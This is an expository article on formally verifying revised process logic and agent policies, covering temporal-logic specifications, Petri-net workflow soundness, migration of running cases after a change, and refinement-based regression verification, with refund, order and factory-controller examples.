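# Formal verification and validation of changed process logic and agent policies

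## What does it mean to verify a process or a policy after a change?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it must do. Computer scientists developed it for programs and circuits, and later applied it to business workflows, access rules and neural networks. All of these change after they have been verified. For example, a company may reorder an approval procedure, an administrator may widen an agent's access, or an engineer may retrain the model that picks an agent's actions. A proof applies to one particular version, so each revision can put an unverified system into service.

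### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses a software agent to handle refund requests. The agent checks the order behind each request. It may then clear a refund of up to €100 for payment or pass the case to a manager. It must pass any request above €100 to the manager, who approves or refuses it. The agent can also refuse a request itself. Every case should end with the money paid or the request refused.

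The process logic fixes which steps may or must happen, in what order and under which conditions. Here it requires a manager's approval before any payment above €100. The decision policy is the hand-written or learned rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. It determines whether the agent believes a claim that a parcel never arrived, asks for a photograph, or refuses. The permission policy lists which actions the agent may take, on what, and how often. It might let the agent call the payment service only for the order named in the case, and only once per order.

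Process logic usually leaves many choices to the decision policy. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel-expense process in which the traveller labels each claim as customer-facing or internal. The label determines who judges the claim, and the process cannot check the label. A traveller with good paperwork does best to choose "customer-facing", because the person who handles those claims aims to approve well-documented ones. The process logic does not forbid this. De Giacomo and colleagues call a rule for making such choices a strategy, and define it as a function from the history so far to the agent's next action.

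### Stating what must hold

A proof requires a mathematical model, usually a state-transition model. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) builds this model from a set of states S, an initial state s₀, and a transition relation R that links each state to its possible successors. For one refund case, a state records the stage reached (received, checked, waiting, cleared, paid or refused), the amount, and whether a manager has approved. R links "checked" to "cleared" only when the amount is at most €100, and "waiting" to "cleared" only when the manager approves. Many states have several successors, so the model covers the choices of the agent and the manager without predicting them.

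An execution is an infinite sequence of states that starts at s₀ and follows R. A finished case repeats its last state. A specification states precisely what every execution must satisfy. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). In the formulas below, "large" means above €100, and "approved" stays true once a manager has approved the case.

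| Operator | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| always, □ | □((paid ∧ large) → approved) | At every moment, if the shop has paid a large refund, a manager has approved it |
| eventually, ◇ | ◇(paid ∨ refused) | Every case reaches payment or refusal |
| until, U | ¬paid U checked | The agent checks the order at some point, and no payment comes before that |

The first formula is a safety property, which informally requires that some bad thing never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's exact definition, an execution that violates a safety property reaches a definite point after which no continuation can repair it, such as the moment when €800 leaves the shop's account without approval. The second formula is a liveness property, which requires that some good thing eventually happens. Any unfinished execution can still go on to satisfy it, so a request that has been open for a year does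 not yet violate ◇(paid ∨ refused). A rule that customers get an answer within fourteen days is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, because an answer on the fifteenth day is too late to repair the violation.

The "until" formula combines a safety property, that no payment happens before the check, with a liveness property, that the check eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The liveness part is easy to overlook. Someone who writes ¬paid U approved for large refunds has required the manager to approve every one eventually, so a proper refusal violates the formula. The "weak until" operator removes that requirement.

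Liveness proofs also tend to need assumptions. If a manager never answers, the case waits forever and ◇(paid ∨ refused) is false, so proving this formula requires assuming that managers answer and that the agent does not stall. Pnueli similarly assumes that, on computers running several programs at once, the scheduler never delays a ready processor indefinitely.

### Checking one change

Now a maintainer lets the agent correct a refund's amount after the refund is cleared but before it is paid, so the customer doesn't have to make a second request. A common precaution after a change is regression testing, which NASA's systems engineering handbook describes as rerunning acceptance tests that the system passed before. The refund system passes them all because none of them uses the new step.

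More tests would help, but they can cover only a small fraction of a large input space. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that where the inputs are finite and few, trying every one of them is a proof. A refund agent that reads free text from customers has too many possible inputs for that. Dijkstra also pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about pᴺ, so a system of a hundred components at 99% has a 37% chance of being right. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure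 instead of treating it as a black box, and the main formal techniques all do this in some way.

Model checking explores every reachable state of a finite model, looking for an execution that violates the specification. For temporal formulas, the tool typically turns the negation of the formula into a small automaton, runs it alongside the model, and looks for an execution that both accept. If there is none, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool prints the execution as a counterexample, such as one in which the agent clears €80, corrects the amount to €800, and pays with no manager involved. The model must be small enough to search. With amounts reduced to "large" and "small", one refund case has at most 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states, but ten cases side by side have up to 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main difficulty with model checking.

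Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument, which a person or a program writes and a proof checker examines step by step. It can cover infinitely many states, so amounts need no simplification. Pnueli sets out the standard argument for a safety property, induction, which shows that the property holds in the initial state and that every transition preserves it. Often the property has to be strengthened first. "Paid and large implies approved" doesn't cover cleared cases, so it cannot justify the step from "cleared" to "paid". Every transition of the old version preserves the stronger statement "if a case is cleared or paid, and large, then a manager has approved it". In the new version, only the correction step fails to preserve it. For liveness, the usual argument uses a quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall forever.

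An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) constraint solver takes a formula about numbers, lists or other data and looks for values that make it true. To check the correction step, an engineer uses the solver to look for a state in which the strengthened statement holds before the step but fails after it. The solver returns an amount of €80 before the step and €800 after it, with no approval. A result showing that no such values exist would have proved the step harmless. A solver can also run out of time. If it returns values that no real execution reaches, the strengthened statement needs repair, but the system may be fine. Many provers and model checkers call an SMT solver for the arithmetic, so the techniques overlap in practice.

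The maintainer repairs the fault by allowing a correction only if the new amount is at most €100 or the case already has an approval. The specification now holds, but a manager who approved €200 may find that the agent has paid €900, because the formula requires an approval without referring to the amount the manager saw. This example illustrates the difference between verification and validation. Verification shows that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation shows that the specification and the model capture what people need and how the world behaves. The usual distinction, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits to Barry Boehm in 1984, is that verification checks whether one is building the product right, and validation checks whether one is building the right product. NASA warns that systems sometimes pass verification and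 fail validation, and says much of the prevention lies in talking with users early and often. Mistaken specifications are a large problem in their own right that no proof technique removes.

### Who makes the changes

In the refund example, a human maintainer wrote the revision, and most verification tools are still designed for that case. AI assistants now draft revisions as well. Retraining also produces revisions, but it replaces the whole neural decision policy and leaves no readable list of edits. Agents can also revise themselves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent at step k as a pair (M, Cₖ) in which only Cₖ changes. The current agent receives material about failures and tries to generate a modification to itself, and a valid modification persists after adoption.

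Researchers in business process management, the discipline of designing and running an organisation's workflows, expect the same of whole processes. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) proposes a class of systems in which improvements "may be autonomously discovered, validated, and applied". Practitioners have been more cautious. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 of them, one of whom did not want agents to change source systems or install applications on their own. None had practical experience with agentic AI, so they were describing expectations.

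*Agentic Business Process Management*, a manifesto by Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of self-modification. Adaptation is a short-term change to one running case that leaves the underlying process model alone. For example, an agent might offer a customer store credit because the payment provider is down. Evolution is a lasting change to process logic, model or policy that affects future cases, such as making store credit the default. An adaptation that works repeatedly becomes a candidate for evolution.

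The distinction matters for verification because adaptation, as the manifesto first describes it, stays within the current process definition. It picks another path through R, and a proof about every execution already covers that path. Evolution changes R itself. Calvanese and colleagues also want execution engines that can deviate from prescribed paths, though, and that kind of adaptation falls outside the verified model even if it lasts for only one case.

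The manifesto says little about how to check such changes. Its suggestions include anomaly detection and the use of language models as judges, and one sentence names formal methods for verifying and validating changes to process logic or agent policies as "a relevant research direction". It proposes no method and reports no results. Earlier work does exist, and the manifesto itself cites a 2004 survey of correctness criteria for changes to running workflows.

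### Three strategies

The simplest strategy is to verify the new version against the specification from scratch. This works for any revision and carries over no mistakes from the earlier proof, but it takes the most work, particularly when the system is large and changes daily.

Comparing the new version with the old takes less work. Suppose the shop lowers the limit for direct payment from €100 to €50. The agent could already send an €80 refund to the manager, and now it must, so the revision only removes executions. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every property of the old version then carries over, including properties that nobody wrote down. To show that a revision only removes executions, engineers usually pair old and new states in a simulation relation. However, comparison also preserves old errors, and it rejects most revisions that add something, since even a harmless correction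 step creates executions that the old version lacked. It also doesn't ensure that actions the agent should be able to take remain possible. For example, a revision that makes the agent refuse every request only removes executions, and it satisfies all three formulas in the table, provided the agent does not stall. To rule out such a revision, a specification must also require that payment stay reachable, which is part of what workflow researchers mean by soundness.

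The remaining strategy is to prove a whole set of changes safe in advance and then stay within that set. The shop can ask for a proof with a variable limit L instead of a fixed limit of €100. The safety formula holds for every L from 0 to 100, because any refund above €100 is then also above L and has to go to the manager. The shop can then accept a new limit after checking that it is within this range, regardless of who or what proposed it. A limit of €150 is outside the range and needs a new proof.

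De Giacomo and colleagues apply the same idea to decision policies. Their "guardrail" for an agent is a set of admissible strategies. In its strictest form, the set contains every strategy that achieves the agent's goal whatever the environment does, provided the other agents keep to strategies in their own sets. An agent can then switch between strategies in its set without a new proof. The guarantee no longer holds if another agent uses a strategy outside its set. It also assumes that each agent sees the full history of the process, but a refund agent with access to a single customer's case does not see that history.

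## Does a changed workflow still run correctly, including for cases already under way?

A workflow handles cases, such as orders, claims or refund requests, and must at least let every case finish. A revised workflow may itself be faulty, or it may work for new cases but fail for those that started under the old version. Researchers usually study both problems with Petri nets, mathematically exact diagrams that Carl Adam Petri invented in the 1960s.

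### Workflow nets

A Petri net has places, transitions and tokens. In a workflow, each transition stands for a task and each place for a condition, such as "credit checked". A token in a place means the condition holds. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The distribution of tokens over the places, called a marking, represents the state of the case.

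A transition with two output places starts two pieces of work in parallel, and a transition with two input places waits until both hold a token. A place with arrows to two transitions represents a choice, because only one of them can take the token.

In 1998 van der Aalst, in *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management*, defined a workflow net as a Petri net with one start place, which no arrow enters, and one end place, which no arrow leaves. Every other place and transition must lie on some path from start to end. The net describes the life of a single case. A small order process looks like this:

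| Task | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| receive order | start | credit to check; goods to pick |
| check credit | credit to check | credit checked |
| pick goods | goods to pick | goods picked |
| ship | credit checked; goods picked | end |

After "receive order", the net holds two tokens, and staff can check the credit and pick the goods in either order or at the same time. "Ship" can happen only after both are done. To keep the net small, the example assumes that every customer passes the credit check, so a case has only six possible markings.

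### Soundness

Van der Aalst calls a workflow net sound if it meets three conditions:

1. From every marking that a case can reach, it can still reach the marking with one token in the end place and none elsewhere.
2. When a token arrives in the end place, all other places are empty.
3. Every task can happen in at least one execution.

The order process meets all three. Suppose a maintainer redraws the split after "receive order" as a choice, perhaps by picking the wrong symbol in a diagram editor, and leaves "ship" as it was. Receiving an order now puts a token in "credit to check" or "goods to pick", but not both. If the token goes to "credit to check", staff check the credit, and the token moves to "credit checked". "Ship" also needs a token in "goods picked", which never arrives, so the case is deadlocked. This breaks the first condition. It also breaks the third, because no case can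 reach "ship".

The reverse mistake keeps the parallel split but lets "ship" start as soon as either task is done. If staff check the credit first, the order can ship before the goods are picked. A token then reaches the end place while another is still in "goods to pick", which breaks the second condition. The workflow system marks the order as finished, but the goods are still on a worker's list, and when the worker picks them, "ship" can fire a second time.

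A token left elsewhere in the net when a case reaches the end place breaks the first condition as well as the second. Every transition in a workflow net has at least one output place, so the leftover token can move or multiply but never vanish, and the case can no longer reach a marking with one token in the end place and nothing else. The second condition therefore follows from the first, but it is still useful in practice because it points to a different kind of mistake.

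Both faults come from a mismatch between a split and the join that follows it. A designer can avoid many such mismatches by closing each parallel split with a join that waits for all branches, and each choice with a join that waits for one. Van der Aalst turns this advice into a test that checks the diagram for two separate routes from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. In the deadlocked version, two such routes lead from the start place to "ship".

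To decide soundness, he adds a transition that takes a token from the end place and puts one in the start place, so that a finished case begins again. His theorem is that the original net is sound exactly when this extended net is live and bounded. A net is live if every transition can fire again at some later point, whatever has happened before, and bounded if there is a fixed limit on the number of tokens in any place. The deadlocked order process is not live, because nothing can fire once the case is stuck. The version that leaves a token behind is not bounded, because each round can add another token to "goods to pick". Liveness and boundedness checks were already standard in Petri net tools, so the theorem made those tools usable on workflows.

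The check uses only the net, so it works whether a person or a language model drew the revision. However, it shows only that a case can finish. A process with a loop is sound if there is always a way out of the loop, even though a case might go round it forever. To conclude that every case does finish, van der Aalst assumes strong fairness, roughly that no possible step is put off forever. He considers this reasonable where people and applications make the choices, and suggests counting how often each task occurs in a case to catch violations.

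### How hard soundness is to check

How long the check takes depends on how the workflow mixes choices with waiting. In a free-choice net, any two transitions that share an input place have all the same input places, so whenever one can fire, the other can too. Parallel splits, choices, loops and their joins all fit this pattern. Van der Aalst reports that soundness can be decided in polynomial time for free-choice nets. He found that only a few workflow products of the 1990s could express workflows that weren't free-choice.

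Some sensible workflows fall outside the class. In one of his examples, a company evaluates a complaint while it waits for the customer to return a questionnaire. Staff may start processing the complaint only once the questionnaire is back or two weeks have passed. The processing task tests for a token that a later archiving task also needs, but the two tasks have different other inputs, so the choice is not free.

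Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* that deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete for arbitrary workflow nets. In the worst case, the memory an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of the net, and the problem is as hard as any that exponential memory can solve. Van der Aalst (1998) had already described the general problem as EXPSPACE-hard, but Blondin and colleagues found that the work he cited shows this only for liveness.

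Even if liveness and boundedness are each hard to check, checking both at once may be easier. In free-choice nets, for example, checking boundedness alone is EXPSPACE-complete, but checking both properties together takes polynomial time. Until 2022, the only known upper bound on the complexity of checking both in general nets came from checking liveness directly, and it grew faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Blondin and colleagues lowered this bound by replacing liveness with a property that is easier to check, that the extended net can always return to its starting marking.

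They also settled how hard it is to check generalised soundness, a stronger property which requires that any number of tokens placed in the start place can all reach the end. A net can be sound for one token but get stuck with two. Generalised soundness is easier to check than ordinary soundness because the check needs only polynomial memory.

These are worst cases. Van der Aalst estimated that most workflow definitions had fewer than 100 tasks and fewer than 200,000 states, which the tools of the 1990s could already search in full. For a single workflow model without data, the computation required is rarely a reason to skip the check after a revision.

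### Soundness and compliance

A sound workflow can still do the wrong thing. Suppose a shop revises its process to make refunds faster. After a clerk registers the request, the manager's approval and the payment now run in parallel, and the system archives the case when both are done. This net is sound because it has the same shape as the order process, but it lets the shop pay a refund before the manager approves it.

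Soundness is the same requirement for every workflow, but rules such as "no payment before approval" come from law or company policy, and someone has to write them down. Checking a process model against such rules is called compliance checking. In temporal logic, the payment rule is ¬pay W approve, where W means "weak until". A model checker explores the six markings and returns the execution "register, pay, approve, archive" as a counterexample. The maintainer can repair the process by adding a place where "approve" puts a token that "pay" consumes. The new version is still sound and now obeys the rule.

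Compliance does not imply soundness either. A process that deadlocks straight after registration is unsound, but it satisfies the rule because it never pays anyone. A revision therefore has to pass both checks. Checking soundness first helps because a sound net is bounded and so has finitely many markings, which guarantees that the search for violations of a temporal rule will end.

Some rules depend on information that the net leaves out. Van der Aalst describes a complaints department in which the person who evaluates a complaint may not also check how it was processed. The net cannot express this rule because a plain token does not record who did what. It also cannot express rules about amounts or deadlines.

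### What data adds

Van der Aalst deliberately leaves data out of the analysis because customers and employees supply much of it, and a mistaken model of their behaviour could hide errors in the workflow. He instead treats every choice that depends on data as if it could go either way, and concludes that a net proved sound without data is also sound with it.

That conclusion holds only if the data never rule out a branch that the proof relied on. Suppose the shop ships orders from customers with a credit score of at least 600 and rejects those with a score below 500. Without the scores, the net shows a choice between two branches, but an order from a customer with a score of 550 can take neither and gets stuck. Data can also make a task unreachable. If a review of large orders sits on a branch that only small orders take, the review never happens, even though the net shows it as possible.

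Leaving data out can also cause false alarms. Suppose the process starts wrapping only if the order is a gift, and later waits for wrapping to finish only if the order is a gift. In the net without data, those two choices are independent, so the analysis finds a deadlock in which the shop waits for wrapping that nobody started. Real orders never reach that deadlock, because both choices depend on whether the order is a gift.

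Petri nets can represent data by giving each token a value, which researchers call its colour. Each task has a condition on the values it takes and a rule for the values it produces. If the values come from a small set, the analysis is a larger but still finite search. Amounts of money have no natural maximum, but if tasks only record them and compare them with fixed thresholds such as €100, the analysis can use the ranges between those thresholds instead of exact amounts and get the same answers.

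Arithmetic removes that safeguard. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a workflow can carry out any computation if it has two numbers without an upper limit and can add one to each, subtract one, and test for zero. No algorithm can decide whether every such workflow can always finish, because that would solve the halting problem. Few real workflows are meant to be general computers, but a verification tool must still either restrict the arithmetic users may write or give up on some inputs.

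Cancellation can have the same effect without any data. When a customer cancels an order, the system may have to clear every task still open for it, however many there are. Petri nets model this with reset arcs, which empty a place when a transition fires. *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs is Undecidable!*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, shows that no algorithm can decide soundness for all such nets. If a designer can guarantee that each place holds at most one token, the number of markings is finite and a search can decide soundness.

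### Processes run by agents with their own goals

The fairness assumption becomes doubtful when agents with their own goals make the choices. In the travel-expense process of De Giacomo and colleagues, an expense handler can return a poorly documented claim to the traveller for resubmission. The handler could always reject or approve the claim instead, so the process can always leave the loop. But the handler's goal in the paper is met if each poorly documented claim is either denied or sent back. The handler can therefore meet this goal by returning the same claim forever, and the traveller never gets a decision.

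For such processes, De Giacomo and colleagues ask which goals the agents can guarantee. A winning strategy guarantees its agent's goal. When an agent has no winning strategy, they fall back on a best-effort strategy, which always exists. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same situations and in others too.

The paper formalises three settings, which differ in who chooses the strategies and what the agents assume about one another. Under central control, a single controller chooses every agent's strategy. In the expense example, the controller can have the traveller send well-documented claims to the expense handler and the rest to the manager, who approves them all.

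In the decentralised setting with explicit assumptions, each agent chooses alone, based on stated beliefs about the others. In the paper's example, the traveller may believe that the manager denies every claim and that the handler approves good claims and returns poor ones. The paper concludes that, under these beliefs, the traveller can guarantee approval only by always going to the handler. The guarantee also requires the paperwork to become good at some point, which the example's formulas do not ensure. If every resubmission is poor, the handler will keep returning the claim forever.

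With implicit assumptions, each agent expects the others to pursue their own goals as well as they can. The algorithm repeatedly discards strategies that are worse than some alternative until no such strategies remain. In the example, the traveller then sends well-documented claims to the handler and risks sending the others to the manager. If the agents must have winning strategies instead of best-effort ones, this setting may have no solution or many, and giving one agent more freedom can reduce another's.

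De Giacomo and colleagues then define four problems:

| Problem | What has to be decided or built |
|---|---|
| Realisability | Whether any strategy guarantees the goal |
| Synthesis | An explicit strategy, winning if possible and best-effort otherwise |
| Model checking | Whether every execution that the allowed strategies can produce satisfies a further rule |
| Guardrailing | Whether the history so far still fits some allowed strategy and, if not, which agent left its set and at which step |

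Realisability and synthesis are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the process specification and the goals. Model checking and guardrailing first need the same computationally demanding construction, but the additional rule adds much less work because the complexity in its size is only PSPACE. Once a guardrail exists, checking a history against it takes time proportional to the history's length.

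So a company could check a new rule against strategies it has already computed, but a change to the process logic or to an agent's goal means repeating the heavy computation. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that worst-case figures are often a poor guide to typical cases, and that tools for a related synthesis problem scale well in practice. They leave an implementation to later work. In their manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues call restricting agents' autonomy through their knowledge and goals "framing", and treat how to build it as an engineering choice. The strategy sets give framing one exact meaning, but nobody has yet shown that computing them is practical for a process of realistic size.

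### Cases already under way

A new version can be sound and compliant and still fail an order that was halfway through the old one. Suppose the shop decides that staff should pick goods only after the credit check. The old version, with the two tasks in parallel, is sound, and so is the new one, with the tasks in sequence. On the day of the change, some orders are between "receive order" and "ship":

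| Finished under the old version | Where the case belongs in the new version |
|---|---|
| neither task | waiting for the credit check |
| credit check only | waiting for picking |
| both tasks | waiting for shipping |
| picking only | no matching state |

The new sequential version has no state for an order with picked goods and unchecked credit. If the system puts the order back to wait for the credit check, staff will pick the goods twice. If it moves the order to picking, staff will pick the goods twice and never check the credit. If it moves the order to shipping, the goods will go out without a credit check. The opposite change, from sequential to parallel, does not cause this problem, because every state of the sequential version has a counterpart in the parallel one.

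*Dynamic Change Within Workflow Systems* (Ellis, Keddara and Rozenberg, 1995) drew attention to errors that occur when a workflow changes while cases are under way, which workflow researchers now call the dynamic change bug. In the paper's example, an electronics company that ships and bills at the same time switches to billing first and shipping afterwards. An order that has shipped but has not been billed moves to the point after shipping in the new version. That point is the archive step, which comes after billing, so the customer keeps the part and never gets a bill.

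A company can avoid the bug by never moving a running case to the new version. Ellis and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The company can abort all work in progress, run both versions side by side, or stop accepting new cases until the old ones have finished, which could take years. Most workflow products of the time ran both versions and tied each case to the version under which it started. This works well for short processes, but van der Aalst's *Exterminating the Dynamic Change Bug* gives mortgages as a case where it does not. Mortgages run for 20 to 30 years, so a process that changes every month would leave hundreds of versions in use. A new law may also require a new step in cases that are already open.

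Van der Aalst calls the transfer of a running case to a new net valid if a case started in that net could reach the same marking. If the new version is sound, a case can still finish properly after a valid transfer. Checking validity directly means listing the reachable markings of both versions. He notes that there can be millions, so he looks for a test on the diagrams instead.

A case can get stuck after moving to the new version even if it has no token in the changed region, meaning the places and transitions attached to an added or removed arrow. Suppose the old version sends a case down one of two branches, and the new version sends it down both and waits for both at the end. The tasks in the middle of each branch are unchanged, so a test that holds back only the cases with a token in the changed region would let a case in the middle of one branch move. That case would finish its branch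 and then wait forever for the other one.

Van der Aalst's algorithm extends the region along paths that leave it and meet again, until it covers everything the change can affect. He proves that a case with no token in the extended region can move safely to the new version. A case inside the region stays on the old version until it leaves.

The method is cautious. When he adds a feedback loop to a five-place example, the extended region covers all the tasks and three of the five places, although the change directly affects only two places and the new task. The method also blocks some cases that could move without harm, though he shows that tokens on the region's border are safe. In the worst case, the running time is factorial in the number of places and transitions. He argues that this is acceptable because the algorithm runs once per change and typical workflows have fewer than 50 places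 and transitions. Since 50 factorial is about 3 × 10⁶⁴, his argument depends on real workflows being far from the worst case.

### Replaying the history

A marking records where a case is, but not how it got there. Suppose the shop inserts a fraud check directly after "receive order". An old order waiting for shipping has a marking that new orders also reach, so its transfer is valid, and it will ship without a fraud check.

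Alternatively, a case may move if it could have produced the same history (the log of tasks started and finished) under the new version. This criterion comes from the WIDE research project. Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2003), in *Supporting Workflow Schema Evolution By Efficient Compliance Checks*, refined it for ADEPT, a workflow system they developed at the University of Ulm. They call such a case "compliant" with the new version, which doesn't mean that it complies with law or policy.

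In the order process, the history "receive order, pick goods" cannot occur under the sequential version, so the criterion catches the dynamic change bug. It also prevents the old order that has had no fraud check from moving to the new version. But the criterion can be stricter than necessary. An order whose goods were picked before its credit was checked has completed both tasks, so it could move to the new version and wait for shipping. Because its history has the tasks in the wrong order, however, replay fails and the order stays on the old version.

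Loops cause more serious trouble. Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam describe a team that develops a marketing concept by meeting the customer, drafting a blueprint and presenting it, and repeats these steps if the customer has further requests. The company then adds two tasks, planning the blueprint and preparing presentations. A project in its second round that has not yet reached the new tasks could easily include them, but its full history cannot be replayed on the changed workflow because the first round took place without them. In a medical treatment that runs in cycles for months, requiring a full replay would keep a patient from benefiting from an improved procedure.

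To check whether a running case can move to a new version of a process, Rinderle and colleagues replay a reduced history of the case on that version. They keep only the current round of a loop that is still running and only the last round of a finished loop. They also require that every started task has read the same data values it would have read under the new version, and that every finished task has written the same values. For example, a revision might make the drafting task read its requirements from a different record. A project where drafting has already begun then cannot move, even though its tasks are in the right order, because the task is working from the old record.

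Replaying thousands of long histories is slow, so ADEPT keeps a status for each task in each case, such as "running", "completed" or "skipped". The system keeps these marks after the case moves on, except when a loop starts again, and together they summarise the reduced history. This makes many checks simple. For example, if a task is marked "completed" in a case, a change that deletes the task cannot be applied to that case.

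In *Relaxed Compliance Notions in Adaptive Process Management Systems*, Rinderle-Ma, Reichert and Weber (2008) looked for even weaker conditions for moving a case. In *Adjustment Strategies for Non-Compliant Process Instances*, Rinderle-Ma and Reichert (2009) studied how to adjust cases that still do not meet them.

### What to do with a case that cannot move

The simplest option is to let the case finish under the old version. This usually does no harm if the change was only for convenience. But if the law now requires a fraud check in every order, the old version lacks that check, so someone has to add it to the case by hand.

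Rolling back means undoing tasks until the remaining history fits the new version. For the order with picked goods and unchecked credit, a worker returns the goods to the shelf, and the order returns to the point before its credit check. Some work then has to be repeated. Rollback is only possible if the task can be undone, so it can't be used for a medicine that a patient has already taken. A company can sometimes compensate instead, for example by asking a customer to send back goods that have already shipped.

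Waiting often takes less work than either. Under van der Aalst's criterion, the order in the example is unable to move only between picking and the credit check. If it stays on the old version until someone has checked the credit, its marking has a counterpart in the new version and it can move. Under ADEPT's criterion it must stay on the old version, because its history will always have the two tasks in the wrong order.

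Moving running cases to a new version of a process is harder when some of them have been changed individually. *On Dealing With Semantically Conflicting Business Process Changes* (Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam, 2003) describes a company whose process writes the invoice before packing the goods. The invoice is often wrong, so staff repeatedly swap the two tasks in single cases, and eventually the company makes the swap official. The cases that staff had already changed now match the new version, but a simple migration procedure rejects them because the arrows it tries to delete from the process diagram are already gone. An agent that adapts single cases and then proposes successful adaptations as the new standard would run into this problem regularly. The solution is to compare the resulting processes before comparing the edits, and to reassign a case to the new version if it already matches.

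The same paper contains a more dangerous example, in which the migration succeeds. A hospital patient has an allergic reaction, and staff add an allergy drug to that patient's treatment before an operation. Later, the hospital adds a new drug to the standard procedure at the same point. Neither drug has been given yet, so the patient's history fits the new version, and the combined process has no deadlock. But the two drugs interact badly. To catch this, the system needs a rule that the drugs must not be combined, and someone with medical knowledge has to write it.

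## When is it enough to compare the new version with the old one?

Comparing the new version with the old one is enough when the old behaviour is worth keeping and the maintainer can state exactly where the new version should differ. Catching the drug interaction in the hospital example requires a written rule, and most organisations have few such rules. But they usually have an old version that has worked acceptably for years, and a maintainer can use it as the specification for the new one.

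### What it means for two versions to match

A trace is the sequence of events that an outside observer sees in a finished or unfinished run, without the internal steps. Two versions are trace equivalent if they can produce exactly the same traces. Trace inclusion requires only that every trace of the new version is also a trace of the old one. When this holds, computer scientists say that the new version refines the old one.

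Take a cut-down refund process with four states: received, checked, paid and refused. A clerk checks the request, which moves it from "received" to "checked", and then either pays or refuses it. The maintainer could revise it in several ways:

| Revision | Complete traces | Relation to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks get a new form but follow the same steps | check, pay; check, refuse | The traces are the same |
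| The shop stops paying refunds | check, refuse | Every new trace is an old one |
| Clerks may also pay without a check | check, pay; check, refuse; pay | Every old trace is a new one |

If every trace of the new version is also a trace of the old one, the new version keeps the old one's safety properties, but it can lose useful behaviour, as it does when the shop stops paying. If every old trace is also a trace of the new version, customers can still get everything they could before, but this condition also permits the unchecked payment.

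Liveness needs a separate argument. If a clerk in the new version stops work after every check, the process produces only unfinished traces that the old version also had, so it passes the inclusion test even though no customer gets an answer. Inclusion in either direction does not guarantee that a workflow stays sound, because removing steps can leave a case stuck and adding steps can create a dead end.

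Full equivalence avoids the lost payments and the unchecked ones, but it also preserves the old version's errors. *Learning-based Assume-Guarantee Regression Verification* (He, Mao and Wang, 2016) describes two email clients, each of which is idle, receiving, outgoing or sent. One client should be in "sent" exactly when the other is in "receiving". In the old version, both clients can start sending at the same moment, so both messages go out but neither arrives. If a programmer rewrites the clients and proves the rewrite equivalent to the old version, it can still lose messages. The repaired client can move from "outgoing" to "receiving" when the other client has priority. The old client never makes that move, so an inclusion test accepts the faulty rewrite and rejects the repair.

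### Matching step by step

Comparing whole traces is awkward because there may be infinitely many. A simulation relation, which is a set of pairs of one new state and one old state, reduces the problem to single steps. The two initial states must form a pair. Whenever the new version can take a step from a paired state, the old version must be able to take a step with the same visible event, and the resulting states must also form a pair. By induction, the old version can then match any run of the new one, so trace inclusion holds. For finite models, a tool can start with all possible pairs and repeatedly delete those that fail the step condition until none fail. The same kind of relation can compare two permission policies.

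A simulation can fail even when the traces match. Suppose that in the old version the clerk decides during the check whether to pay or refuse, so that version has two "checked" states, each with one way out. In the new version, the four-state process above, the clerk decides after the check. Both versions produce "check, pay" and "check, refuse", but the new "checked" state allows both outcomes, and neither old state can match it. This cannot happen if each event leads the old version to only one possible next state, because a simulation then exists whenever the old traces include all the new ones.

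Some revisions replace one step with several. Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, study AI agents that redesign chips and the programs that run on them. In one of their examples, a single write to memory becomes a request followed later by its completion. They require four things of such a refinement:

1. Every initial state of the detailed design has a matching initial state in the coarse one.
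2. Zero or more coarse steps with the same visible events match each detailed step. If there are zero, a count of the remaining work must fall.
3. A detailed design that has not finished can always take another step.
4. When the detailed design finishes, the coarse design has finished with the same result.

The count cannot fall forever, so the detailed design cannot keep taking steps forever without advancing the coarse one. Together with the third condition, this means the idle clerk no longer passes.

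### Regression verification of factory controllers

Programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory machinery, stay in service for decades while products and sensors change, so maintainers revise their software often. *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that proves that a revision keeps the old behaviour except where the maintainer wants a change.

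A controller reads the sensors, executes its program, sets the motors and other outputs, waits, and repeats this cycle for as long as it runs. In the original program of the paper's introductory example, a crane carries every workpiece from a magazine to a conveyor belt. The revised program uses a new sensor to detect metal and takes metallic workpieces to a stamping machine first. Non-metallic workpieces should travel as before.

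The check proceeds as follows:

1. The tool translates both programs into state-transition models. It unrolls loops and inlines subprograms, which is possible because a controller program must finish within its cycle.
2. It joins the two models and feeds both the same sensor readings.
3. The maintainer states the condition under which the outputs must agree, here □¬metal.
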